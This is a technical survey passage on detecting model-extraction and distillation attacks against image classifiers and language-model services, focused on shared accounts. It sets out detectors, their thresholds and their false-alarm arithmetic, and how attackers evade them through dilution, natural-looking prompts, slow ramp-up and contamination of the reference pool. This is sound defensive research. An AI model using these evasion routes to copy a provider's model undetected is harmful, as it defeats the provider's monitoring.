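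*SEAT* (Zhang, Chen and Wagner, 2021) also compares queries with one another, using an encoder trained to recognize similar pictures. This can reveal extraction because extraction queries often resemble one another in ways that benign queries do not (*A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*, 2025). The detector suits attacks that send many variants of the same picture.

A detector that looks for near-copies among an account's queries might suffer less from dilution than one that averages over a window. Pictures from nine colleagues don't make the near-copies sent by the attacker's script any less alike, although they could push one copy out of a short window before the next one arrives. However, colleagues who photograph the same street also send near-copies, so the detector might flag them too.

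The available results for SEAT come from accounts that carry only attack traffic. *FDINET* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2023) retested it on four tasks. On a face classifier, with batches of 500 queries, SEAT caught 79% and 89% of batches from two attacks that alter pictures, but none from two attacks that send natural photographs. With batches of 50, it caught at most 43% from any attack on any task. SEAT's resistance to dilution by benign queries is therefore still a conjecture, and it may detect few attacks that use natural photographs even without dilution.

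### Comparing class by class

The most recent of these detectors is Account-aware Distribution Discrepancy (ADD), which Mei, Zhang and colleagues presented at the AAAI conference in *Defense Against Model Stealing Based on Account-Aware Distribution Discrepancy* (2025). The later *D-ADD* paper extends it. ADD uses features that the protected model computes while producing its answer, so the provider doesn't have to train a separate network.

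For every class, the provider stores the average and the covariance of the training images' features. (The covariance describes how the features vary together.) ADD keeps the features of each account's latest N queries, sorts them by the class the model predicted, and computes the same statistics for each class in the window. The distance for class c is

$$d_c = \lVert \mu_c^r - \mu_c^a \rVert^2 + \mathrm{tr}\left[\Sigma_c^r + \Sigma_c^a - 2(\Sigma_c^r \Sigma_c^a)^{1/2}\right],$$

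where μ is an average, Σ is a covariance, r marks the training images and a marks the account. The first term is large when the account's pictures sit in the wrong place, and the second is large when they spread out in the wrong way. The account's score is a weighted sum,

$$S = \sum_c \frac{n_c}{N}\, d_c,$$

where n_c is the number of queries in the window that the model assigned to class c.

ADD compares queries with training data one class at a time, which is an advantage on shared accounts. If it compared the whole window with the whole training set, a customer who only ever sends three of the ten classes would look abnormal. Instead, it compares that customer's cat images with the cat images in the training set and ignores the missing classes. The mix of classes on a shared account may change whenever a different colleague starts work, and a detector should not mistake that for an attack.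 Mei and colleagues also tried a version without the division into classes, and it did poorly on honest users who sent only a few classes.

The extended version, ADD+, also moves each query's features towards the centres of the classes to which the model assigns it. Pictures from an unfamiliar camera usually have one clear class, so they move close to its centre. Unrelated pictures are pulled weakly towards several centres at once, so they hardly move. This separates the two groups further before the detector computes any distance.

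ADD+ did very well on accounts with a single kind of user. Mei and colleagues set the thresholds so that 95% of benign windows passed. For the CIFAR-10 model, with windows of 16 queries, 0.03% of attack windows also passed. When the benign users sent photographs from STL-10, a dataset with nearly the same classes but a different source, 3% to 6% of attack windows passed.

The test with mixed traffic covers a much narrower range of mixtures than VarDetect's. Mei and colleagues let the attacker mix in genuine test images, but at most one for every ten attack images, or one for every hundred on two easy tasks, so attack images always made up at least about 91% of the mixture. They measured the accuracy of the resulting copy rather than how often ADD+ caught the attacker. On CIFAR-10, with 5,000 genuine images in the mixture, the copy reached 89% accuracy without the defence and 27% with it.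 Training on the 5,000 genuine images alone would have given 70%, so the attacker would have done better against the defence without the attack images.

Even within this range, more benign images helped the attacker. With 500 genuine images instead of 5,000, the copy's accuracy under the defence was 11%, about the same as random guessing among ten classes. The direction of this trend should worry a provider with shared accounts, but the experiment stops at 91%, so it can't show what happens at 8%.

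Mei and colleagues defend short windows on the assumption that benign-looking pictures are scarce. Suppose ADD passes a window if at least a tenth of its pictures look benign, and the attacker has 1,000 such pictures. By their calculation, the attacker can get at most 10,000 queries past the detector if the window is long, but only 5,000 if it holds five queries. An attacker who reuses these pictures risks exposure because the provider could notice the repeated features.

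This argument is reasonable for a lone attacker but fails for a shared account. The mapping firm's staff send 9,200 legitimate pictures a day, almost all of them new, and the script can hide its queries among them indefinitely. A short window makes detection harder still, because at an 8% share, a window of 16 queries contains an average of 1.3 attack pictures, which gives ADD very little to measure.

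### Voting on batches

FDINET classifies each query separately, then scores the account by the fraction labeled malicious in a batch of 50 or 500 queries. The provider first picks, for each class, 20 to 100 training images that the model recognizes with high confidence. When a new query arrives, FDINET measures how far the query's features lie from those of the chosen images in the predicted class, at five depths in the network. A small classifier uses these distances to label the query benign or malicious.

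Yao and colleagues measured how many benign pictures an attacker must add before FDINET accepts the batches. They used batches of 50 and raised the benign fraction in steps of ten percentage points. An attacker with 50,000 attack queries needed between about 75,000 and 241,000 benign ones, depending on the task and the attack. The attacker could therefore evade FDINET when attack queries made up between 17% and 40% of the total, and 28% or 29% on traffic signs. The mapping firm's script accounts for a far smaller share of queries than any of these.

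A simple calculation shows why the vote handles dilution badly. If FDINET calls a fraction u of attack pictures and a fraction v of honest pictures malicious, the average score of a mixed account is

$$\rho u + (1-\rho)v.$$

The threshold for traffic signs was 0.77. If attack pictures make up 8% of an account's pictures, they can add at most 0.08 to its score, even if FDINET flags every one. For the average score to reach the threshold, FDINET would also have to flag 75% of the benign pictures.

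Longer batches don't solve this unless the threshold also falls. Yao and colleagues set the threshold three standard deviations above the average for benign batches. If the verdicts were independent, that margin would shrink by a factor of about three when the batch grew from 50 to 500 queries, but the traffic-sign threshold rose from 0.77 to 0.78. Longer batches make an account whose average lies below the threshold even less likely to be flagged, because its score varies less around that average.

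FDINET's small classifier is trained on an outside dataset to recognize malicious pictures. For three of the four tasks, including traffic signs, two of the attacks used different photographs from that same dataset. A provider might not have pictures from the attacker's source, in which case FDINET might need an even larger attacker share to raise an alarm.

### Longer windows at a 10% share

HODA comes closest to testing whether a longer window can make up for a smaller share of attacker queries. It measures how hard each picture is for the protected model. During training, the provider saves 5 or 11 successive versions of the model. HODA runs each query through all of them and finds the first version after which the predicted label never changes. The later that version, the harder the picture. Normal traffic contains many easy pictures, but attack traffic contains very few.

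HODA counts how many of an account's queries fall at each level of difficulty and compares this histogram with the normal one using the Pearson distance, which is 1 minus the correlation between the two. The provider has to store only 5 or 11 counts for each account, however long the window is. A shared account violates Sadeghzadeh and colleagues' explicit assumption that each account belongs to a user with an email address or phone number and that the provider can separate every user's queries from everyone else's.

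When all the queries were attack queries, the version of HODA with 11 saved models caught every simulated attacker after 100 queries, with false alarms on 0.02% of benign windows. Sadeghzadeh and colleagues then gave the attacker 1,000 normal images to mix in, reusing them when they ran out, until attack queries made up as little as 10% of the traffic. They also lengthened the window to up to 4,000 queries. Detection improved as the window grew. With long enough windows, HODA had a high detection rate for every attack except Knockoff attacks on the CIFAR-10 model at a 10% share. The false-alarm rate stayed below 0.2% throughout.

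This fits the rule that the window must grow as 1/ρ². For small shares, the Pearson distance falls roughly as ρ² and its random error falls as 1/n, so the rule should hold at least approximately for HODA. If an undiluted attack takes 50 queries to detect, a 10% attack would take about 5,000, slightly more than the longest window in the experiment. Sadeghzadeh and colleagues had no more images to test with, but they expected a longer window to catch the remaining attacks. By the same rule, detecting an attack at the mapping firm's 8% share would take about 7,800 queries, less than a day of the firm's traffic.

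That estimate is probably optimistic, because the benign users' images came from the same test set that defined normal traffic. When Sadeghzadeh and colleagues simulated benign users with STL-10 photographs instead, HODA flagged 5.27% of those users after 100 queries. Raising the threshold from 0.154 to 0.25 removed nearly all of these false alarms with almost no loss of detection, but only against attackers who did not share an account.

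HODA's threshold would be much lower with a long window. It was 0.290 for 50 queries and 0.154 for 100, so doubling the window roughly halved it. If it kept falling at that rate, it would be about 0.004 for 4,000 queries. HODA would then flag every honest user whose photographs differed from the test set by even slightly more than that. A provider that raised the threshold to avoid this would lose much of the benefit of the longer window.

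## Tests on mixed language-model traffic

Queries to a language model are less predictable than the pictures sent to a traffic-sign classifier. One account may send homework questions, contracts and computer code in the same afternoon, and an extraction query can read just like a benign one. Liu, Guo and Dong tested a detector on text queries in June 2026. Like HODA, it relies on long windows, but they also tested it with an attacker share of 5%, half the smallest share in HODA's tests.

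### Scoring a window of text

The detector uses only the text of the queries. A sentence encoder, a small neural network, turns each query into a list of numbers called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings. Liu, Guo and Dong used the public encoder bge-small and scaled every embedding to the same length.

The provider also needs a pool of past queries that it believes to be benign. To score a window T of n queries, the detector draws 20 batches of n queries from this pool, computes the squared MMD between the window and each batch, and averages the results:

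$$S(T) = \frac{1}{20}\sum_{r=1}^{20} \mathrm{MMD}^2(T, B_r),$$

where B_r is the r-th benign batch. The estimate of each squared MMD leaves out every query's similarity to itself, so a window drawn from the same source as the pool scores zero on average.

The detector measures similarity by combining four Gaussian kernels. Their widths are 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 times a base width, which Liu, Guo and Dong set from the median distance between benign queries. The narrow kernels respond to clusters of near-identical queries, and the wide ones to broader changes of topic.

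The detector sets its threshold using only benign traffic, so the provider needs no examples of attacks. The detector draws 1,000 pairs of batches from the benign pool, computes the squared MMD for each pair, and takes the 95th percentile of these values as the threshold. Any window that scores higher raises an alarm.

The false-alarm rate was far below the 5% that a threshold at the 95th percentile would normally give, because the threshold comes from single comparisons, whereas a window's score averages 20 of them. Averaging removes most of the random variation due to the reference batches. By the standard variance formula, this cuts the standard deviation of a benign window's score by almost half. The detector flagged 5.3% of benign windows when Liu, Guo and Dong compared each window with one batch, and 0.3% when they used five.

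### Fourteen pairs of attack and normal queries

For the main test, Liu, Guo and Dong put together fourteen pairs of datasets, each with one source of attack queries and one source of normal queries:

- One pair sets medical questions generated by an attack against medical questions from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations.
- One pair uses reading-comprehension questions from a dataset called SQuAD. The attack wraps them in a template, and the normal queries are the plain questions.
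- Four pairs use MeaeQ, an attack that takes its queries from Wikipedia text. The normal queries are social-media posts, news items and two sets of film reviews.
- Eight pairs use an older attack on services built with BERT, an early language model. It sends either random words or ordinary text from Wikipedia, and the normal queries come from four public datasets.

The tests used a fifth of the normal queries in each pair, and the rest formed the benign pool. Each window contained 1,500 queries. There were 50 benign windows, 50 with only attack queries, and 50 at each attacker share of 5%, 10%, 25% and 50%. The whole procedure was repeated with three random seeds.

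The detector flagged 0.3% of the benign windows. It caught 59.0% of windows with a 5% attacker share, 93.7% with a 10% share, and every window with a share of 25% or more. The mixture formula predicts the steep rise between 5% and 10%, because doubling the share quadruples the squared distance.

The 0.3% false-alarm rate amounts to six alarms in 2,100 benign windows, but those windows were not independent. Fifty windows of 1,500 queries take 75,000 queries, and BoolQ, one of the datasets, contains only about 16,000 questions, so the same benign queries must appear in many windows. The rate is therefore based on less evidence than 2,100 independent windows would provide.

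The average detection rate at a 5% share combines rates that vary widely between attacks. The table shows how often the detector caught each of the two versions of the BERT attack at that share.

| Normal queries | Attack with random words | Attack with Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences (SST-2) | 88% | 53% |
| Pairs of sentences (MNLI) | 65% | 11% |
| Reading-comprehension questions (SQuAD) | 86% | 4% |
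| Yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) | 91% | 4% |

Random words are easy to distinguish from almost any benign text, but Wikipedia text is much harder to distinguish from SQuAD and BoolQ questions, which are about Wikipedia articles. Even at a 10% share, the detector caught the Wikipedia attack in only 61% of the SQuAD windows and 51% of the BoolQ windows, compared with at least 99% of windows in each of the other twelve pairs. A provider whose attackers send natural text on its customers' usual subjects should expect results closer to the right-hand column than to the 59.0% average.

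At the other extreme, the detector caught the templated SQuAD attack in every window, even at a 5% share. The attack and the normal users drew on the same dataset, so the detector was probably responding to the template. That makes the result less encouraging for shared accounts, because honest applications use templates too. The tutoring company might put the same instructions in front of every pupil's question, and if the provider's benign pool contained few such prompts, the detector could mistake the company's normal traffic for an attack.

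### Mahalanobis distance, SEAT and PRADA

Liu, Guo and Dong ran six other detectors on the same windows, after adapting them to text embeddings and setting their thresholds from benign traffic. The figures below are averages over the fourteen pairs for three of these detectors and the MMD detector.

| Detector | False alarms | 5% share | 10% share | 25% share | 50% share | Attack only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
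| MMD | 0.3% | 59.0% | 93.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Mahalanobis | 14.2% | 70.5% | 83.2% | 91.9% | 99.0% | 100% |
| SEAT | 13.6% | 31.7% | 64.5% | 93.2% | 97.9% | 100% |
| PRADA | 7.3% | 18.9% | 25.4% | 58.2% | 66.3% | 77.8% |

The Mahalanobis detector measures how far each query's embedding lies from the average benign embedding, then averages these distances over the window. It gives more weight to deviations in directions where benign queries vary little. It detected more attacks than MMD when 5% of the queries came from the attacker, but it would also raise about 142 false alarms per 1,000 benign windows, compared with about three for MMD.

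Most of those false alarms came from a few pairs. On the medical pair, the false-alarm rate averaged 33.3% over the three seeds with a standard deviation of 47.1 points, so the detector must have flagged every benign window with one seed and none with the other two. Its detection rate at a 5% share had the same average and standard deviation, so the apparent detections on that pair probably came from a bad threshold.

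The Mahalanobis detector did much better than MMD when its threshold kept false alarms low. When MeaeQ's queries were mixed with social-media posts, news items or short film reviews, it flagged fewer than 1% of benign windows and caught about 99% or more of the 5% attacks. MMD caught 54%, 28% and 95% of them, respectively. A provider might therefore do better with the Mahalanobis detector on an account with very uniform traffic, if it first checked the threshold on many new benign queries. An account shared by people with different jobs is unlikely to have such uniform traffic.

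Some of the difference also comes from Liu, Guo and Dong's cautious MMD threshold. On five of the pairs, lowering it from the 95th to the 90th percentile raised detection at a 5% share from 74.4% to 83.6% and false alarms from zero to 1.6%. The choice of encoder mattered about as much. Across five encoders, detection at a 5% share ranged from 52.0% to 72.1% on all fourteen pairs, and false alarms stayed below 2%.

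The text version of SEAT counts how many pairs of queries in a window are unusually similar. On images, many similar pairs suggest an attack. Text attacks can also contain unusually few similar pairs, so Liu, Guo and Dong let the detector raise an alarm in either case. This change increased its average detection rate over the five shares from 33.9% to 78.2%, but false alarms rose from 7.0% to 13.0%.

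PRADA sometimes became less likely to catch an attack as the attacker's share of queries grew. With film-review sentences and the Wikipedia attack, it caught 69% of windows at a 25% share, none at 50%, and all of them at 100%. The adapted version raises an alarm when its score is too low or too high. As the attacker's share grew, the score probably moved from one side of the normal range to the other, so a roughly even mix of attack and benign queries looked normal.

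Both detectors did worse with their original procedures, performing no better than raising alarms at random. PRADA flagged 51.6% of benign users' query streams and 49.0% of attackers', and SEAT flagged 14.3% of benign accounts and 15.0% of attackers'.

### From 100 queries to 1,500

Liu, Guo and Dong varied the window length on five of the fourteen pairs. When attack queries made up 5% of the traffic, the MMD detector caught 1.2% of windows with 100 queries and 74.4% of windows with 1,500. When they made up 10%, it caught 4.8% and 93.6%, respectively. The false-alarm rate stayed between zero and 1.2% throughout, so with 100 queries the detector flagged diluted attacks hardly more often than it flagged benign traffic.

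These five pairs were easier than average, since the same detector with 1,500 queries caught only 59.0% of attacks with a 5% share across all fourteen pairs. The direction of the result is still clear and matches the earlier calculation that halving the attacker's share quadruples the window a provider needs.

A window of 1,500 queries is practical for a busy shared account. Ten people who each send 30 queries a day would fill the window in five days, and an attacker with a 5% share of the traffic would have collected only 75 answers by then. A long attack also gives the provider many chances to detect it. At a 5% share, an attacker would need the account to send 60,000 queries, or 40 windows, to collect 3,000 answers.

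If the detector caught 4% of windows, as it did for the Wikipedia attack on SQuAD and BoolQ, and the windows were independent, it would raise at least one alarm in 40 windows about 80% of the time. But a false-alarm rate of 0.3% per window would also produce at least one alarm on about 11% of benign accounts that sent as many queries. A provider that kept watching would therefore need a stricter rule than a single alarm, and would lose some of the detection gained by watching longer.

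### Attack queries in the benign pool

The detector can recognize an attack only if the benign pool contains few similar queries. Liu, Guo and Dong added attack queries to the pool, set the threshold again, and measured the detector's performance with one random seed.

| Attack queries in the pool | Benign windows flagged | Detection at a 5% share | Detection at a 10% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.1% | 59.7% | 90.0% |
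| 1% | 1.1% | 31.0% | 88.6% |
| 5% | 62.7% | 0.3% | 57.4% |
| 10% | 93.9% | 62.6% | 0.0% |

The mixture formula explains this odd pattern. If a fraction ε of the pool consists of attack queries, the pool's distribution is $(1-\varepsilon)P_b + \varepsilon P_a$. Subtracting it from the distribution of an account with attacker share ρ leaves $(\rho-\varepsilon)(P_a-P_b)$, so

$$\mathrm{MMD}(P_T,P_{\text{pool}}) = |\rho-\varepsilon|\,\mathrm{MMD}(P_a,P_b).$$

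The detector therefore measures the difference between the account's share of attack queries and the pool's. When 5% of the pool's queries are attacks, an account with a 5% attack share looks normal. A benign account and an account with a 10% attack share both differ from that pool by five percentage points, and the detector flagged them at similar rates, 62.7% and 57.4% respectively. With a clean pool, an account with a 5% attack share also differs by five points, and the detection rate was 59.7%.

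Attack queries probably make up well under 5% of a large provider's total traffic, so a pool drawn from all customers might be safe. Comparing a shared account with its own past queries is riskier. This would be a natural way to allow for unusual but honest users, but if the attacker was already active when the provider collected the reference queries, ε would equal ρ and the score would no longer reflect the attack.

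An attack that grows slowly can have a similar effect. Khilar tested a different detector, which sets its threshold from the preceding eight weeks of traffic. It caught a full-size attack in 95% of weeks when the attack began suddenly, but in only 12% when the attack had grown gradually over those eight weeks. A provider can reduce the risk by keeping an old reference pool that later traffic can't change, although the pool becomes less representative as customers' interests shift.

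### Queries that look normal

Liu, Guo and Dong also measured how much detection fell when the attack used queries that resembled benign traffic. They tested one pair, MeaeQ against short film reviews, with two ways of choosing the queries. When the attack made up 5% of queries, detection fell from 84% to 70% with one method and to 78% with the other. At 10% or more, the detector still caught every window.

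The more normal-looking queries also produced worse copies. The original attack produced a copy that judged 76.4% of test reviews correctly, compared with about 67% for either alternative. Since guessing would be right about half the time, the copy lost roughly a third of its advantage over guessing. In this test, at least, the attacker gained little by making the queries look normal. But the test covered only one sentiment-classification task, and Liu, Guo and Dong acknowledge that a stronger attacker might do better.

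*Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, October 2026), a later benchmark, gives less reassuring results. It retested MMD, PRADA and SEAT on the queries of two attacks on large language models. Liu and Dong, who built the MMD detector with Guo, also worked on the benchmark. One attack, SeqKD, takes its queries from a fixed pool. Four-fifths of the pool is real users' prompts to chatbots, and the rest comes from public question sets on subjects such as mathematics and science. The other, QEDKS, starts with three questions, then generates 498 more from templates and 499 as follow-ups to the model's answers.

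Each attack sent 1,000 queries, which the benchmark split into 20 batches of 50. No benign queries diluted them.

| Detector | SeqKD batches flagged | QEDKS batches flagged | Benign batches flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 0 of 4 |
| PRADA | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 1 of 4 |
| SEAT | 1 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 0 of 4 |

MMD and SEAT easily detected QEDKS, whose templates and follow-up questions make its queries distinctive, but neither detected SeqKD. Liu, Zhao and colleagues conclude that these detectors respond to how an attack generates its queries, so attacks with natural-looking queries are much harder to identify. PRADA was ineffective against both attacks.

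If an attack's queries have the same distribution as benign ones, the MMD between them is zero whether the attacker sends 5% of the account's queries or all of them. At the mapping firm, the queries of nine honest employees masked the strange pictures sent by a tenth, but MMD could not detect an employee who distilled a language model with ordinary prompts even if that employee were the account's only user.

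The benchmark may exaggerate the problem because its batches were very short. A window of 1,500 SeqKD queries would contain about 300 from the public question collections, and the MMD detector might detect them if honest customers rarely asked such questions. Four benign batches are also too few to measure the false-alarm rate. A detector that flagged half of all benign batches would have about a 6% chance of flagging none of these four.

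Natural queries don't necessarily produce a worse copy either. In the benchmark's comparison of attacks on a Llama model, the SeqKD copy averaged 61.1% on six tests and the QEDKS copy averaged 59.1%. With the Qwen models used to test defences, the SeqKD copy scored 57.6% and the QEDKS copy 63.3%. A provider therefore can't count on an attacker's copy losing accuracy as it did in the film-review experiment.

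### Assembled windows and real conversations

Liu, Guo and Dong made their mixed windows by combining datasets rather than collecting queries from shared accounts, though they describe the windows as a test of traffic from several users. Each window contained a fixed number of attack queries, and all the benign queries came from the same dataset as the reference pool.

VarDetect's dilution test had the same weakness, and the 0.3% false-alarm rate may also not hold for an account whose honest users send unfamiliar queries. Only the medical pair used benign queries that people had sent to a chatbot, and those queries were all on one subject.

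An alarm also leaves the provider to find the attack queries and identify who sent them. At a 5% share, a flagged window contains 75 attack queries and 1,425 benign ones, and the score applies to the whole window. A reviewer who read 20 queries at random would see one attack query on average, and none about 36% of the time. A reviewer who found all 75 would still not know who sent them.

Khilar retested the MMD detector on real conversations from WildChat, pooling each week's English-language queries and replacing some of the benign accounts with 50 attacking accounts. This represents an attack spread over many accounts, but the detector doesn't use information about which account sent each query, so its input is much like the traffic of one large shared account. The attacking accounts made up 14% to 50% of the accounts in a window and sent about 1,640 queries a week.

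The detector caught 60% of attacks that used machine-generated mathematics problems, 32% of those that used generated programming tasks, and 27% of those that used real users' prompts on a narrow subject. It caught only 1% of attacks that used a broad set of generated instructions or a random selection of real prompts. These rates are far below the perfect detection that Liu, Guo and Dong reported at attack shares of 25% and above, but the results aren't exactly comparable because Khilar gives the attack's share of accounts rather than of queries.

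Even with a better threshold, the detector would have missed many attacks. When Khilar chose the threshold afterwards so that exactly 1% of benign windows exceeded it, the detector caught 58% of the mathematics attacks. When ordinary prompts replaced half of each attacking account's queries, it caught only 7%.

In normal use, a provider has to set the threshold in advance from past traffic. Khilar did this with a target of 1% false alarms, but the MMD detector flagged 11.6% of benign windows. The number of users and the topics they asked about changed from week to week, and the MMD score changed with them.

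## Keeping false alarms off benign shared accounts

Benign traffic also varies from account to account. A law firm's questions differ from a game studio's, and collecting more of them doesn't remove the difference. Liu and colleagues measured a 0.3% false-alarm rate, but they used one pool of benign queries for each test, so that rate doesn't account for this variation. A provider has to allow for it when judging real accounts, and will miss some attackers as a result.

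### Differences between honest users

Suppose each user has a typical suspicion score, the average over all their queries. Among honest users, typical scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of τ. If k honest users share an account and send equal numbers of queries, the account's long-run average score has a standard deviation of τ/√k, because high and low scorers partly cancel out.

Now let one of the k users start copying the model, which raises that person's typical score by δ. The account's average rises by δ/k. Relative to the normal spread between accounts of that size, the rise is

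$$\frac{\delta/k}{\tau/\sqrt{k}} = \frac{\delta}{\tau\sqrt{k}}.$$

The signal therefore weakens as 1/√k, provided that the threshold comes from accounts with k users. The table shows detection rates when δ is 5τ and the provider accepts false alarms on 1% of honest accounts. These rates are calculated, not measured experimentally, and assume that typical scores follow a bell curve and that the window is long enough to make sampling error negligible.

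| Users on the account | Detection, threshold set on accounts of this size | Detection, threshold set on single-user accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 2 | 89% | 60% |
| 5 | 46% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 23% | almost none |
| 25 | 9% | almost none |
| 100 | 3% | almost none |

With ten users, the attacker raises the account's average score by 0.5τ. The threshold for ten-user accounts is 0.74τ, so the provider catches the attacker only if the honest users' scores also happen to be somewhat high. If the provider used the single-user threshold of 2.33τ instead, the average would almost never reach it. Using the ten-user threshold on single-user accounts would flag about 23% of the honest ones.

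A longer window doesn't remove this limit. If σ is the spread of a user's queries around that user's typical score, the average over n queries from an honest account has variance

$$\frac{\tau^2}{k} + \frac{\sigma^2}{n},$$

and only the second term shrinks as n grows. The earlier calculations assumed that all honest accounts had the same average, so a long enough window could reveal any attacker. Here, more queries measure the account's average more precisely, but they can't show whether an honest group would have had the same average.

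Long windows can cause false alarms if the provider sets its threshold by drawing random queries from all its customers. The threshold falls towards zero as the window grows, while the differences between accounts stay the same. For ten-user accounts with τ equal to 0.2σ and a target of 1% false alarms, the detector would flag about 2% of honest accounts with windows of 100 queries, 18% with 1,500 and 38% with 15,000.

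The provider can avoid this by calibrating on whole accounts and keeping each account's queries together. Khilar reached a similar conclusion about weekly traffic. Shuffling accounts or queries to simulate normal weeks erased the clusters and trends that honest users produce, so only whole past weeks gave usable thresholds. Those weeks also had to be recent. Thresholds set once on early weeks flagged 12% of later attack-free weeks, against a target of 1%, partly because the later weeks contained more extreme individual users. Khilar advises providers to expect about twice their target false-alarm rate even with better calibration.

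Confirming a low false-alarm rate requires testing many accounts, not just many windows. One of Khilar's detectors raised no false alarms in 960 windows, but the windows came from only 24 weeks, and windows from the same week resemble one another. The result therefore rules out only false-alarm rates above about 12%, whereas 960 independent windows would have ruled out rates above 0.3%. By the same arithmetic, a provider would need to test about 1,000 benign shared accounts without a false alarm to support a claimed rate of 0.3%.

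### Unequal users and accounts of unknown size

People who share an account rarely send equal numbers of queries. If user i sends a fraction w_i of them, the standard deviation of the account's average is τ√(Σw_i²), the same as for 1/Σw_i² equal users. Suppose one employee at the mapping firm sends half the pictures and the other nine split the rest evenly. The account's average then varies as much as it would with 3.6 equal users. With a threshold set on honest accounts with the same split, the provider would catch an attacker 99% of the time if the attacker were the heavy user, but only 4% of the time if the attacker were one of the others.

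Real volumes can be far more uneven. *ServeGen* (2025), a study of requests to language models in commercial use, found that 29 of 2,412 clients (people or applications) sent 90% of the requests. An account whose 2,412 users followed this pattern would vary at least as much as one with 36 users who each sent the same number of requests.

The provider may not know k, the number of users on an account. Suppose it sets its threshold for ten equal users. If there are only five, it flags 5% of honest accounts instead of 1%. If there are 20, it flags hardly any honest accounts but catches only 1.5% of attackers, compared with 11% under the right threshold. Total volume is a poor guide to the number of people, since *A Year in LLM Serving* (2026) suggests that the heaviest users in its data may be automated applications, proxies or model routers rather than individuals.

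Colleagues also tend to have similar scores, so averaging reduces the spread less than the formula predicts. If the typical scores of people on the same account have a correlation of 0.2, the spread for ten users rises from 0.32τ to 0.53τ. A threshold set for a 1% false-alarm rate without accounting for this correlation flags about 8% of honest accounts. Raising the threshold to restore the 1% rate lowers the detection rate from 23% to about 8%.

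Comparing an account with its own past avoids much of this trouble. The provider doesn't need to know k, and stable differences between accounts cancel out. *ServeGen* found that clients behave fairly consistently, which gives this approach some support, although its examples concern the timing of requests over 48 hours rather than their subject. But a new employee or project can move an account's average as far as an attacker would, and the account's history may already contain the attack.

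### Rare attackers and false alerts

Even a low false-alarm rate can produce mostly false alerts, because honest accounts far outnumber those with an attacker. Suppose a provider monitors 100,000 shared accounts, and 100 of them contain an attacker who sends 5% of the account's queries. A detector with the rates from Liu and colleagues' tests, 59% detection and 0.3% false alarms, would flag 59 of those 100 accounts and about 300 of the 99,900 honest ones, so only about one alert in six would be correct.

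Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made the same point about software that detects break-ins on computer networks, and concluded that the false-alarm rate is what limits its performance. In the example, if the detector caught all 100 attackers with its false-alarm rate still at 0.3%, one alert in four would be correct, compared with two in three if it still caught only 59 but its false-alarm rate fell to 0.03%.

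If differences between honest accounts raised the false-alarm rate to 3%, only about one alert in 52 would be correct. The Mahalanobis detector caught 70.5% of the diluted attacks but flagged 14.2% of benign windows, so only about one in 200 of its alerts would be correct. These figures assume that one account in 1,000 has an attacker, a proportion that a provider can only estimate roughly.

The effect of a published false-alarm rate on benign users also depends on whether it counts requests or accounts. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates that new methods have cut the data distillers collect by around 90% to 99%. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) puts the false-positive rate of Anthropic's classifiers below 0.1% and says customers may have to pay for legitimate requests that the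 classifiers block. If that rate counts requests, a benign account that sends 10,000 a day could have up to ten blocked daily. If it counts accounts, up to one in every 1,000 benign accounts would be flagged.

One remedy is to follow the first alarm with a second check. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* describes such a system for blocking harmful conversations. A classifier that uses little compute screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier instead of refusing them, so the system can tolerate more false alarms from the first classifier. If a second check of the 359 flagged accounts confirmed 90% of those with an attacker and 5% of the honest ones, the provider would be left with 53 correct alerts and 15 false ones.

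That calculation holds only if the two checks make different mistakes. If an honest account scored high because its users ask about an unusual subject, a second check based on subject matter would probably flag it too. The second check needs other evidence, such as the account's past behaviour or an explanation from its owner.

### Testing the same accounts every week

A provider runs its detector repeatedly, so false alerts accumulate. If the detector flagged a random 0.3% of honest accounts each week, about 14% of them would receive at least one alert within a year. Khilar ran weekly tests with a target false-alarm rate of 1% on traffic without an attack, and a quarter of the runs raised an alarm within 16 weeks. With independent tests at exactly 1%, 15% of runs would have raised one. The actual weekly rate was nearly 2%, which is enough to explain the difference.

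Alerts on real accounts wouldn't be random, though. The same 300 honest accounts might cross the threshold every week because their users have unusual interests. A rule that waits for two alerts in a row would then remove few false alarms. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies instead of acting on every signal, but waiting helps only if honest accounts return to normal in the meantime.

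Sequential tests limit how much the risk of a false alarm accumulates over time. In Abraham Wald's version, from the 1940s, the provider keeps a running product that starts at 1. Each week, the provider multiplies it by the probability of that week's score with an attacker present, divided by its probability without one. The provider raises an alarm when the product reaches 1/α, which is 100 for α = 1%. For a benign account, the product has an expected value of 1, and the chance that it reaches 100 is at most 1%, however long the provider watches.

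With an attacker present, an alarm takes about

$$\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{D(P_1\Vert P_0)}$$

weeks on average, where P₁ and P₀ are the distributions of weekly scores with and without the attacker, and D is the average weekly rise in the logarithm of the product. If the scores follow a bell curve and the attacker raises them by one standard deviation, D is ½ and detection takes about nine weeks. If the attacker raises them by half a standard deviation, it takes about 37.

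The provider usually doesn't know P₁. A conformal test martingale, which Khilar recommends, needs only past benign scores. Each week's score gets a p-value, roughly the fraction of past scores that were at least as high, and the provider multiplies the running product by

$$e(p) = \frac{1-p+p\ln p}{p\,(\ln p)^2}.$$

A week with a middling score (p = 0.5) multiplies the product by 0.64, and a week with p = 0.05 multiplies it by 1.78. With 320 past scores, the smallest possible p-value is 1/321, which multiplies the product by 9.4. Two such weeks bring it to about 89, so even an obvious attack takes at least three weeks to reach 100. In Khilar's development data, this method delayed one detector's typical first alarm from week 1 to week 3 for an undisguised attack. When ordinary prompts replaced half of the attack's queries, the alarm moved from week 3 to week 15.

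A false-alarm limit α of 1% per account permits 999 false alarms among 99,900 benign accounts. Setting α to 0.01% permits about ten. Since detection time is proportional to the logarithm of 1/α, this hundredfold reduction only doubles it.

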